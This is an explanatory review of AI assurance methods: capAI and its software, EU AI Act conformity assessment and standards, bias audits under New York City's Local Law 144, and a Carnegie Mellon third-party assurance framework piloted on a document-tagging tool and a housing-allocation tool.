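Companies may find 40 items hard to manage on paper. In *CompAI*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, van Schaik (2023) turned capAI into open-source software. It guides each employee through the protocol, shows how far the company has got towards compliance, and produces the datasheet and the scorecard. Van Schaik also devised a maturity model, a scale for rating how well an organisation follows capAI.

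He then interviewed and surveyed professionals from the organisations DEUS and BUKO, who rated the software very useful. The review also found that the software should make the protocol quicker to complete and that people should not need detailed knowledge of the Act to use it. This is a significant criticism because Floridi and colleagues had described capAI as "ready-to-go and easy-to-use".

The thesis provides evidence about usability, from a small group of people who judged the software more than the procedure behind it. It did not measure whether capAI helps a company find faults. A study could test this by giving two teams the same flawed system, letting only one use the protocol, and comparing the faults they find.

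### Who assesses what under the final Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, two years after capAI appeared. Article 43 provides different routes for different systems:

- For most of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, education and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system under Annex VI. No outside body takes part.
- For biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance, the provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own "common specifications". Otherwise it needs a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out conformity assessments, which works under Annex VII.
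- For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys, the provider follows the usual procedure for the product. That procedure must also cover the Act's requirements for AI.

Under Annex VI, the hiring company would confirm that its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act, examine the technical documentation to see whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems, and check that the design process and monitoring plans match the documentation. It would then sign a declaration of conformity, add the CE mark and register the tool.

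capAI produces much of the evidence for these checks, but the claim that it satisfies every requirement for self-assessment is too strong. None of the 40 items mentions human oversight or cybersecurity, and the Act required both even in draft. The company would need to add items on how a recruiter can overrule the ranking, for example, and on how the tool resists tampering. The datasheet needs an update too, because the final Act also asks for a short description of the system's inputs and how it works.

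A notified body can see much more than the public can from a scorecard. It examines the quality management system and the documentation, can see the training and test data where necessary, and can run its own tests. If all other reasonable methods fail, it can ask for access to the model itself. After it issues a certificate, it audits the provider periodically. Certificates last up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for products.

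*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed some of these arrangements when it amended the Act in July 2026. Notified bodies that already assess products can start assessing the AI inside them, but must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Manufacturers allowed to assess their own products can still do so if they apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for the AI. The Commission's AI Office becomes responsible for any third-party assessment of certain systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and delegates the work to a notified body. The company pays the notified body directly, so the assessor still depends on fees from the companies it assesses.

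### Changes and monitoring after release

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment if it substantially modifies the system. For systems that continue to learn in use, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned it in advance, covered it in the first assessment and described it in the documentation. The hiring company could therefore retrain its model every three months as planned. If it later wanted the tool to mark written tests as well as rank applications, it would probably need a new assessment.

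capAI includes an item on how the company will update its system, but no item on deciding when an update is large enough to require a new assessment. A company that uses the protocol should add one, since this decision determines whether anyone looks at the whole system again.

If an employer that buys the hiring tool substantially modifies it, the employer becomes its provider under the Act and takes over the provider's duties. The 2026 amendments specify what help the original company must give, including documentation, information about known weaknesses and access for testing. The original company can avoid this obligation by stating clearly that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, but that would make little sense for a tool that is already high-risk.

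Article 72 also requires post-market monitoring, in which the provider gathers and analyses data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning about them. capAI covers monitoring well, with items on changing data, declining performance and thresholds for action, but its items on complaints and solving problems do not mention the authorities.

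The Commission was going to impose a standard template for the monitoring plan. The European Union has replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, so that companies can adapt their plans to their own systems. The Commission must publish both by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

### The current timetable

The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of the companies that provide and use them. The dates are now:

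- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws.
- **2 August 2030** for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

The last date is necessary because the Act largely exempts systems that are already on the market when the rules begin. If the hiring company lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling that version to private employers for years without a conformity assessment, unless it significantly changes the design. The exemption saves companies from reassessing every old product, but it also gives them a reason to launch before the deadline and put off improvements afterwards.

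The EU gave two main reasons for the delay. Member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will supervise the system, and the technical standards were not ready.

### Harmonised standards

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, it requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate but sets no accuracy figure for a hiring tool. Harmonised standards are meant to supply more technical detail. If a company follows a harmonised standard whose reference has been published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the company meets the requirements the standard covers. Neither following capAI nor holding an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives a company this presumption.

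Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards at the Commission's request. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated in October 2026. To save time, they decided to skip the final vote on a draft if an earlier consultation went well, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as an exceptional and temporary measure. Comments from the consultation will go into the next version of each standard, so companies may have to start with a version that has known weaknesses.

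One harmonised standard, EN 18286, is ready. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, and CEN-CENELEC announced it in July 2026 (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). Before a published standard can take legal effect, the Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the Act (European Commission, *General FAQ*). EN 18286 passed this stage on 14 October 2026, the date Digital Policy Alert gives for its entry into force. The other standards, including those on risk management, cybersecurity and logging, were still in development that month.

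EN 18286 gives companies an official alternative to capAI for organising their work, with a legal benefit. CEN-CENELEC write that it "changes everything", but it applies to every sector and deals with how a company manages quality, so the hiring company would still have to decide how many good applicants its tool may overlook. The gap in standards affects biometric systems more directly. Their providers cannot choose self-assessment and will need a notified body until harmonised standards or common specifications cover the relevant requirements.

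Because most providers will assess themselves, the people who write the standards will greatly influence what those providers check. Outsiders have had trouble following the drafting. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

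## Criterion audits and New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have their hiring algorithms audited, more than four years before the EU's rules for such tools are due to apply. It was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "criterion audit" for checking a system against a law or standard, and applies it to the New York law. All six authors work for BABL AI, which has used the method for paid audits since 2022, so they know the work well but also have a commercial interest in it.

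### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to "automated employment decision tools". Such a tool uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, which substantially assists or replaces an employer's own judgement about whom to hire or promote. Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026), a guide updated in June 2026, lists three duties for an employer that uses one to screen people for a job in the city:

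- An independent auditor must examine the tool for bias every year, starting before the employer first uses it.
- The employer must publish a summary of the results.
- The employer must tell candidates about the tool at least 10 business days in advance.

The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or hold a financial stake in a company that does. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules and enforces them.

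The law puts these duties on employers even though most of them rent their tools from software companies. The city has authority over employers within its borders but not over software companies based elsewhere.

At a minimum, the audit must compare results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It doesn't have to cover age or disability.

### The impact ratio

The comparison uses the impact ratio. Suppose a tool passes 30 of 100 applicants in one group and 50 of 100 in the group it selects most often. The selection rates are 0.3 and 0.5, and the impact ratio for the first group is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. A ratio of 1 means the tool selected both groups at the same rate. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

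The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool. Federal guidelines on employment discrimination do contain a threshold, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact". This is a rule of thumb, so a ratio of 0.6 would be a reason to investigate but would not prove that anyone broke the law.

The ratio also leaves out a good deal:

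- **Chance.** If the tool had passed 3 of 10 people in one group and 5 of 10 in the other, the ratio would still be 0.6, but a difference of two people could easily be luck.
- **Reasons.** A tool that checks for nursing licences might score 0.6 because fewer applicants in one group have a licence. A tool that picked people at random would score close to 1 and be useless.
- **The employer's cut-off.** Suppose 50 of 100 people in each group score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them come from one group and four from the other, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.
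- **The alternative.** Employers don't have to publish the same figures for human recruiters, so an applicant can't tell whether a person would have treated her group better or worse.

### The criterion audit step by step

The rules specify little beyond the calculation. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave open how auditors should get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The criterion audit is one way to settle these questions.

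Like Falco and colleagues, Lam and colleagues model their audits on financial auditing. They call for published criteria based on a specific law or standard, trained and accredited auditors, and publication of at least some of the results.

An auditor could test the tool directly, but Lam and colleagues base their procedure on checking tests that the company has already done. This is quicker for a company with many algorithms, and it means that auditors don't have to judge the quality of their own testing. They accept that direct testing may give better protection against rubber-stamping. The procedure has five steps:

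1. **Scoping.** The auditor learns how the tool works, how people use it and whether the company has tested it for bias.
2. **Documents.** The company submits evidence for each criterion. The auditor forms a first opinion and can ask for more documents or interviews.
3. **Verification.** The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for example by reading official messages or watching an engineer repeat the calculation that gave 0.6, and then reaches a final opinion.
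4. **Report.** The auditor publishes the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The company may see a draft first to correct factual errors.
5. **Certification.** The tool receives a certificate stating whether it passed or failed.

Throughout the audit, the auditor has to decide whether the evidence is relevant and sufficient, whether it contains serious misstatements, and whether the company is trying to deceive them or game the process. These decisions require knowledge of the subject, such as statistics or ethics, and training in audit procedure and quality control. Lam and colleagues admit that most AI auditors currently learn on the job.

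### Criteria that go beyond the law

Lam and colleagues wrote 14 criteria for audits under New York City's law, in three categories. One category covers disparate impact, which means unequal results for different groups of people, whether or not anyone intended them. The law explicitly requires only this analysis. They added the other two categories because they doubt that a company can analyse bias properly if nobody is responsible for it or has thought about how it might arise.

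| Group | Criteria | Example of the evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | 8 | If an impact ratio is below 0.8, a justification for the group's disadvantage |
| Governance | 3 | Proof that the person or committee responsible for bias can influence changes to the product |
| Risk assessment | 3 | An assessment less than a year old that considers several aspects of each risk, such as likelihood and severity |

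The groups are meant to inform each other. For example, if the risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results, the auditor who reads it should tell the colleague checking the impact ratios. That colleague can then ask whether the company's definition of "selected" accounts for this.

The criteria also correct some weaknesses of using the ratio alone. The company has to calculate how uncertain each ratio is and, for tools that select people, test whether the difference could be due to chance. It must justify what it counts as a positive outcome, such as an interview or a job offer.

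A tool with an impact ratio of 0.6 can still pass if the auditor accepts the company's justification. Lam and colleagues want criteria that lead to an "unambiguous opinion", but many of theirs depend on words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently rigorous", which two competent auditors might interpret differently. The company must also assess risks from the perspective of the people affected, but no criterion requires it to consult them.

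Kim and colleagues, who rate systems on a maturity matrix, count the criterion audit among the few end-to-end audit frameworks. It covers risks from every stage of the lifecycle, but auditors usually apply it to a finished tool, which is too late for the questions asked in SMACTR's scoping stage.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

The department's rules define "substantially assist" narrowly. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. Two employers could therefore use the same software on similar applicants, and only one would need an audit.

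*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. It concludes that industry lobbying narrowed the definition of covered tools until most companies considered theirs exempt. Some of the researchers had taken part in the public consultation on the rules, so they were not neutral observers, but the wording of the rules supports their point that employers have wide discretion.

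For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After the researchers checked the findings and contacted the employers, the total was 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices (3%). Only 11 employers had published both.

The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers sent only to applicants. On the other hand, the researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers already known to have published an audit, so 5% may be too high for employers in general.

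These figures cannot show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer is complying. Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York, an outcome that some supporters of the law may have wanted.

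Auditors don't necessarily determine whether the law covers a hiring model either. In BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025), the auditors treated a model as covered without determining whether it was. This is a flaw in the law that a better audit method could not fix, because employers that consider themselves exempt have no need to hire an auditor.

### Reasons to keep a bad result private

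Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the results. Published audits may therefore not represent the market, though sixteen interviews are too few to establish how often clients withhold them.

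Employers have a financial reason to hide a poor result. Wright and colleagues calculate that breaking the city's law could cost at most $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day at the highest rate. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 might help the people suing. The law offers no protection to employers that publish. Such protection might lead more employers to publish their results, but it would also remove some of the pressure to fix a biased tool.

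### Missing people and unrealistic data

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found less favourable results in a larger collection of audits. *Auditing the Audits* covers every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. Two of the paper's six authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation. Of the 116 audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the much lower share in *Null Compliance*, because a report can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one is enough for an audit to be counted. All the low ratios involved race or ethnicity, either alone or combined with sex.

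Applicants often don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. In several audits, applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest.

To see why this matters, suppose the tool in the earlier example also assessed 50 people of unknown race. If they all belonged to the disadvantaged group and the tool rejected every one, it would have passed 30 of 150, and the ratio would fall from 0.6 to 0.4. If it had selected all 50, it would have passed 80 of 150, and the ratio would rise to about 1.07. (Both figures keep the other group's selection rate at 0.5.)

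Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many people had missing information. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that the people with missing information are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these people had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%.

Both the law and the framework contribute to this problem because neither limits how many people an audit can leave out. The city requires auditors to state the number, and the criteria of Lam and colleagues require the company to disclose it. The city's official guidance also prohibits guessing people's race or sex. A limit would be easy to add, but auditors might then have to turn away companies whose applicants prefer not to state their race or sex.

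The city also lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is statistically sound because a ratio based on only a few people can be misleading, but the exemption often leaves out Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives. Under the criterion audit, the company must at least justify the omission and show the auditor the group's size and selection rate.

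An audit may also include hardly any of the employer's own applicants, because it can pool results from several employers that use the same tool. If there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data instead, as 16% of the reports did. One report used scores from a random number generator, which should produce similar ratios for every group, whatever the real tool does.

### Audits without a published failure

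BABL AI's *Harver Platform 2025 Bias Audit* (2025) concludes that Harver's bias testing and results were "prepared, in all material respects, in accordance with the criteria". This opinion covers how well Harver did its testing, which a company could do properly even if its tool were biased.

Software companies may present the result more simply. Eightfold AI's *Responsible AI* (2026) says "We passed" about BABL AI's March 2026 audit of Eightfold AI's Matching Model, which scores job candidates. The company says it publishes the full figures, and on a similar page from July it warns that the audit "does not certify that the model is bias-free".

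Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic information was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. They don't name the auditor in their discussion, but both reports they cite as examples are by BABL AI.

The explanation may be innocent, since companies could fix problems before the audit or keep a failed audit private. But Lam and colleagues themselves warn about "opinion shopping", in which companies look for the most lenient auditor. Little prevents auditors from making their audits easy to pass, and an auditor with stricter independence rules than its competitors may lose business. BABL AI states that its fees do not depend on its decision. This removes the most direct incentive to pass a client, but the client can still hire a different auditor the next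 year.

Financial auditing has the same weakness, but also has regulators, licences and a long history of rules on independence. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on similar institutions, which AI auditing mostly lacks. The method would be more convincing if BABL AI published how many of its audits had ended in a fail, even without naming the clients.

Auditors who spoke to Groves and colleagues had great difficulty getting data from employers and software companies. They also disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and the researchers identified four roles that people in the business play. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list problems with the law's data requirements, coverage of different groups and metrics. They work for Eticas, which developed software for these audits.

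Nobody appears to have tested whether a criterion audit finds more faults than a simpler one. Eightfold's software might be a good first case to study. BABL AI audited it for Eightfold, and another firm, BLDS, audited how the bank Morgan Stanley uses it. A researcher with access to both sets of evidence could compare what the auditors found, after allowing for differences in the data.

### The state's audit of enforcement

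The city has relied on complaints to enforce the law, but applicants can hardly complain about a tool they haven't been told about. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study in 2024, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action a year later.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement of the law. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post by Timko and Schmidt for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits. The auditors found inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete records and inadequate checks of employers' bias audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that they called enforcement "ineffective".

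In a sample of 32 companies, the department had found one case of possible non-compliance, whereas the state's auditors found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers and software companies. Some of these companies may turn out to be exempt, but the difference suggests that the department could have found many more cases to follow up without any change in the law.

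In the city's defence, Wright and colleagues note that regulators commonly let companies judge whether a rule applies to them, and that the law gave the department no powers to investigate proactively. The department points out that other laws against discrimination still apply, so publishing an audit doesn't make a biased tool legal. Wright and colleagues think the law has at least started to make employers measure their tools and consider whether they need them.

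The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but that does not yet show that enforcement has improved. In January 2026, DLA Piper advised employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. Audits have continued in the meantime. BABL AI completed one of Eightfold's AI Interviewer in June 2026, and its *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026) still has separate findings on disparate impact, governance and risk assessment.

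Some changes to the law would make it easier to enforce. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the city before they start using a tool, and the city to keep all audits in one public place. Some employers replace last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, which makes it hard to see whether a tool has improved. A register would not include employers that consider themselves exempt, so the city would also need to change the definition of which tools the law covers. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives to the result.

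## A third-party assurance process tried on two systems

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University want outside assessors to start work while an organisation is still deciding whether to build a system. Auditors who check hiring tools under New York City's law, by contrast, usually start once the tool is complete. The group presented its framework in 2026 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, after trying it on two real systems, a large company's tool for tagging business documents and a government agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The trials revealed plausible problems but tested only about half of the method.

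### Five requirements

Kim and colleagues looked for gaps in existing tools for responsible AI and turned them into five requirements. An assurance process should:

1. examine both the process of building a system and the outcome;
2. cover the whole lifecycle and everyone involved, from executives to the people the system affects;
3. give assessors clear instructions;
4. lead to concrete recommendations for improvement;
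5. have evidence that it is usable and effective.

The second requirement responds to earlier tools that concentrated on modelling, neglected the decision to build the system and gave little thought to its users. The fourth responds to what Kim and colleagues see as the excessive breadth of the EU AI Act and NIST's framework, which auditors increasingly rely on.

Kim and colleagues prefer the word "assurance", which they take from business accounting. They say a financial auditor checks whether a company's statements are accurate, while someone providing assurance might also ask employees for feedback, watch how they work and inspect quality controls. They want this broader kind of review for AI because audits have rarely made companies accountable. They attribute this partly to auditors studying a model and overlooking the organisation around it.

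### Six roles and their questions

The assessor first finds a named person for each of six roles, then interviews them about each stage of the lifecycle. The table gives one example question for each role.

| Role | Who they are | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Executives and heads of units who set goals and policies | Which alternatives without AI did you consider? |
| Designers | Product managers, domain experts and others who turn a business need into a technical problem | How did you translate the real-world problem into an AI problem? |
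| Developers | Data scientists and engineers | How did you choose the model and the way to train it? |
| Deployers | People who test the system in practice and fit it into existing work | How do you know when to go back to an earlier version? |
| End-users | People who use the system's output in their work | How do you use the output to make a decision? |
| Impacted communities | People the system affects, and their advocates | How could this model affect you? |

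One person can have several roles, and several people can share one.

The assessor uses a responsibility matrix to decide where to ask more questions. The matrix is a grid with roles down one side and lifecycle stages along the top, and each cell shows how involved that role is in that stage. Project managers often use such grids to distinguish the people who do a piece of work from those who are accountable for it and those the team only consults or informs.

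Kim and colleagues leave the cells blank because responsibilities differ from one system to another. This is sensible, but to get the top score for involving people, a team must match the "ideal" version of the grid, which somebody has to write first. If the organisation writes it, it partly sets the standard it is assessed against.

The assessor also collects the data, models, documentation and source code, including any code the team used to analyse its results. These are meant to show whether the interviewees' account is right.

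### One row of the maturity matrix

The assessor then scores the system on a maturity matrix, a table that describes poor, fair and good practice for each topic. Its 41 topics fall into five groups, from the "value proposition" (the case for having the system) to monitoring. No group covers retirement, although the optional interview questions include one for leaders about what would make them shut the system down.

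Each topic gets one score for process and another for outcome, which makes 82 scores in all. According to the template for the final report, DSSG's *AI Assurance Report*, the assessor bases the process scores on the interviews and the outcome scores on the artifacts. (DSSG, short for Data Science for Social Good, is the name under which the group publishes its materials.)

"Organisational feasibility", one of the first topics, concerns whether a system suits the way people already work. In simplified form, the row looks like this:

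| Score | Process | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging | The team has not considered how people do the task today or how the system would fit in | The present way of working is better in every relevant respect |
| Basic | The team has considered how people do the task today, but may not have agreement to the changes | The system requires major changes to people's work and does not fit in well |
| Intermediate | The team has agreement on how the system will fit in, but could learn more about current practice | The system requires major changes but still fits in overall |
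| Industry-leading | The team has agreement, without that shortcoming | The system fits in and matches existing best practice |

Suppose a hospital is developing a tool that predicts which patients will miss their appointments, so that clerks can phone them the day before. The developers have watched the clerks at work and know how they choose whom to call, but have never asked the clerks' manager to agree to a new routine, so the process score is Basic.

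The hospital's records show that the predictions are ready at six in the evening, an hour after the clerks go home, so the hospital would have to introduce an evening shift that nobody wants. The outcome score is also Basic.

The line between Basic and Intermediate is fairly clear here, because the manager has either agreed or not. The line between Intermediate and Industry-leading is much less clear, because a team can always learn more by talking to another clerk, and two assessors could easily disagree about when it has learned enough.

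The matrix needs correcting in four of the five groups, where the top outcome score for involving people describes a team that has *not* used their input. This is evidently a slip, and a sensible assessor would ignore it, but it falls short of the "minimal ambiguity" that Kim and colleagues promise for their criteria.

The content of the matrix also depends heavily on the researchers' own judgement. They drew on earlier tools, industry practice and their experience of building AI systems, and the same sources define the "industry expectations" used in the grades. The older *Responsible AI Maturity Model* (Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues, 2023) drew on a broader group of more than 90 specialists and practitioners to arrive at 24 dimensions for Microsoft, though it rates a whole organisation and not a single system. Kim and colleagues also expect the assessor to check which laws and standards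 apply to the system, such as the US Federal Reserve's guidance on the models that banks use.

### From 82 scores to one grade

The scores determine a grade from 1 to 4 for each group of stages:

- **Grade 1:** the assessor could not score at least one item because of inadequate access.
- **Grade 2:** at least one score is Lagging, so the system falls short of baseline expectations.
- **Grade 3:** the lowest score is Basic, so the system meets the baseline but lacks evidence of best practice.
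- **Grade 4:** every score is Intermediate or better.

The lowest of these grades becomes the grade for the whole system. The hospital's results might be as follows:

| Stages | Lowest score and reason | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Value proposition and problem formulation | Basic: the predictions arrive after the clerks have left | 3 |
| Data collection and processing | Intermediate: the records have small gaps | 4 |
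| Statistical modelling | Intermediate: the team tried only a few models but had good reasons for its choice | 4 |
| Testing and validation | Basic: the team compared the tool only with the clerks' present method | 3 |
| Deployment and monitoring | Lagging: nobody has planned what to do if the tool causes harm | 2 |
| **Whole system** | | **2** |

The hospital could raise its overall grade to 3 by putting basic safeguards in place and writing a procedure for returning to the old method. It would not have to test the procedure yet. If it had refused to show the assessor its appointment records, its overall grade would have been 1, however good everything else was.

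This strictness prevents a team from using tidy paperwork to make up for a missing safeguard, and it means that an organisation that hides its data gets a worse grade than one that reveals a fault. But readers can learn little from the overall grade alone. A system with one Lagging score gets the same grade as a system with 40, and a gap in the documentation can lower the grade as much as the lack of any plan for dealing with harm. Readers therefore need the full list of scores, which the template includes.

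A system can also earn Grade 4 without any score above Intermediate, even though the grade stands for "state-of-the-art industry standards". Kim and colleagues want assessors to keep recommending improvements until a team is Industry-leading, but the template provides recommendations only for Lagging and Basic scores.

The rules also do not cover a system that has not yet reached the later stages, even though the researchers particularly want early assessments and an assessor would ideally visit after every stage. An assessor at the idea stage could grade the value proposition but would have to improvise an overall grade.

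### The document tool and the housing tool

Two members of the research team tried the framework on both systems, in interviews of one to two hours each.

The document tool was meant to label a company's business documents to speed up the next steps in handling them. The company, which had more than 1,000 employees, had already withdrawn it. The researchers interviewed a designer, two developers (one of whom had also handled deployment) and a leader, but none of the tool's intended users.

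According to the leader, the business was eager "to show that they're doing something in the AI domain". Senior people pushed the project through with little evidence that it was technically feasible. They also failed to consult the intended users properly, and the designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". It was poorly received in testing, and the company never deployed it.

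The housing tool was still in testing, at an agency of similar size. The researchers interviewed seven people there: three who had each worked on design, development and deployment, one leader and three end-users. One end-user wanted to know how the model's output affected people, but had no way to get concrete information. This is an important gap in a system that helps decide who receives housing, and a test of the model's accuracy would not have revealed it.

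Staff turnover had left gaps in what people knew about both systems. Three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and an end-user found it "a little messy" to answer questions about work from long ago. The leader interviewed about the document tool had joined only after the modelling ran into trouble and had no part in the original case for building it. That leader was also the source for the company's motives, which weakens one of the study's most striking findings.

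Kim and colleagues conclude that organisations should bring in assessors early, before people leave or forget. If an organisation can do only one assessment, they think the idea stage may be the most valuable time for it. SMACTR also starts before anyone has built the system, but its auditors are the organisation's own employees.

An assessment at the idea stage could not replace later ones, because the assessor would have no model to test and perhaps no data to inspect, and would mostly judge whether a plan was plausible. A warning also might not have saved the document tool, since managers who went ahead with little technical evidence might have ignored an outside assessor too.

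### Who struggled with the questions

Some interviewees without a technical background found the questions difficult. One end-user of the housing tool understood the framework in theory, but found it so far from their usual way of thinking that they doubted whether they had been helpful. They also thought people in need of housing might not understand the questions "at all".

The researchers did not check this, because they interviewed nobody who needed housing. Their list has only two main questions and one follow-up for affected people. The first, about how the model could affect them, is clear. The second is about their role in assessing the model's impact on their community, and most housing applicants probably have no such role. An assessor might learn more by asking applicants what happened when they applied and whether anything about their situation was missing from the form.

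Kim and colleagues accept that assessors will have to rephrase questions for different people, and they want training to cover this. To save time and money, interviewees suggested reserving the process for high-risk systems, asking people less about stages they don't know well, and replacing some interviews with emails. But by email, the assessor couldn't follow up a hesitant answer on the spot, and might miss the kind of candid remark that clarified the document tool's history.

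### Six experts

The researchers also interviewed six people with experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. Three had worked for large financial companies, two were lawyers at a large car company, and one was a director at a non-profit organisation. Each heard a presentation of about ten minutes and then gave an opinion.

The six experts mostly thought the framework was sound and easy for experienced professionals to learn. One expected it to "promote trust" if the whole industry adopted it, since outsiders currently know little about what organisations do. The director at the non-profit thought the formal assessment of an idea was new and valuable, but found the framework less suitable for general-purpose models. Another expert repeatedly called the framework too high-level. Three of the six thought companies would be more willing to take part if their industry had its own version.

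One of the car company's lawyers could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to third-party assurance. The lawyer argued that internal teams often know both the business and the AI system better than an outsider would. That is a good reason to interview those teams, as the framework does, but a weaker reason to let them assess their own employer.

Both lawyers wanted the assessors to keep working with the organisation, and the organisation to commit to improving where it scored badly. That commitment could make the recommendations more effective, but it could also compromise the assessors' independence, because after a year or two they would be grading the results of their own advice.

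### Missing outcomes

The first of the five requirements is to examine outcomes as well as process. In the pilots, however, Kim and colleagues collected no data, performance results or documentation, so they had no artifacts for the outcome half of the matrix. They report no grade for either system. Under their rules, both would presumably have received grade 1, for inadequate access.

The researchers acknowledge this limitation and reply that outsiders often struggle to get such material unless a law requires organisations to hand it over. This is generally true, and the auditors of New York's hiring tools found the same. But these two organisations had already agreed to take part, and the researchers do not say whether either refused a request, though a refusal would itself have been a useful finding.

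The researchers can't tell from interviews alone whether the housing tool ranks people accurately or works equally well for different groups. They also had to rely on what people remembered and chose to tell them. An assessor with the project's early documents could have checked whether the company really built its document tool to impress people.

The design of the study limits the evidence about process too:

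- The researchers based the matrix partly on their interviews about the document tool, then applied it to the same tool. It was therefore likely to fit. The housing tool was a fairer test.
- The people who tried the framework belonged to the team that designed it. No outside assessor used it, and the experts judged it from a short talk.
- Two of the researchers independently analysed three interview transcripts and largely agreed about the themes. This does not show that two assessors would give a system the same scores.
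- Both pilots looked back at decisions that people had already made, so the advice to start early rests on hindsight. Nobody has yet used the framework on a new idea and then followed the project.

Kim and colleagues describe the trials as early and exploratory, and rightly point out that most tools for responsible AI offer no evidence of this kind. They are also unusually open about what went wrong. The trials show that a few hours of structured interviews can reveal problems that a test of the model would miss, but they are much weaker evidence that the matrix or the grades add anything to the interviews.

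### A test of effectiveness

Kim and colleagues call for a randomised study over several years to determine whether the framework works. Assessors would use the framework to find problems in an AI system, recommend solutions and work with the organisation to carry them out. They would repeat the assessment over time to see whether the system had improved more than it would have with another method or the organisation's usual practice.

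If the researchers judged success by scores on the maturity matrix, teams that had used the matrix would have an unfair advantage because they would know what the assessors wanted to see. A better measure would be something that matters outside the framework, such as how often the housing tool misses people who later become homeless. Ideally, whoever measured this would not know which teams had used the framework.

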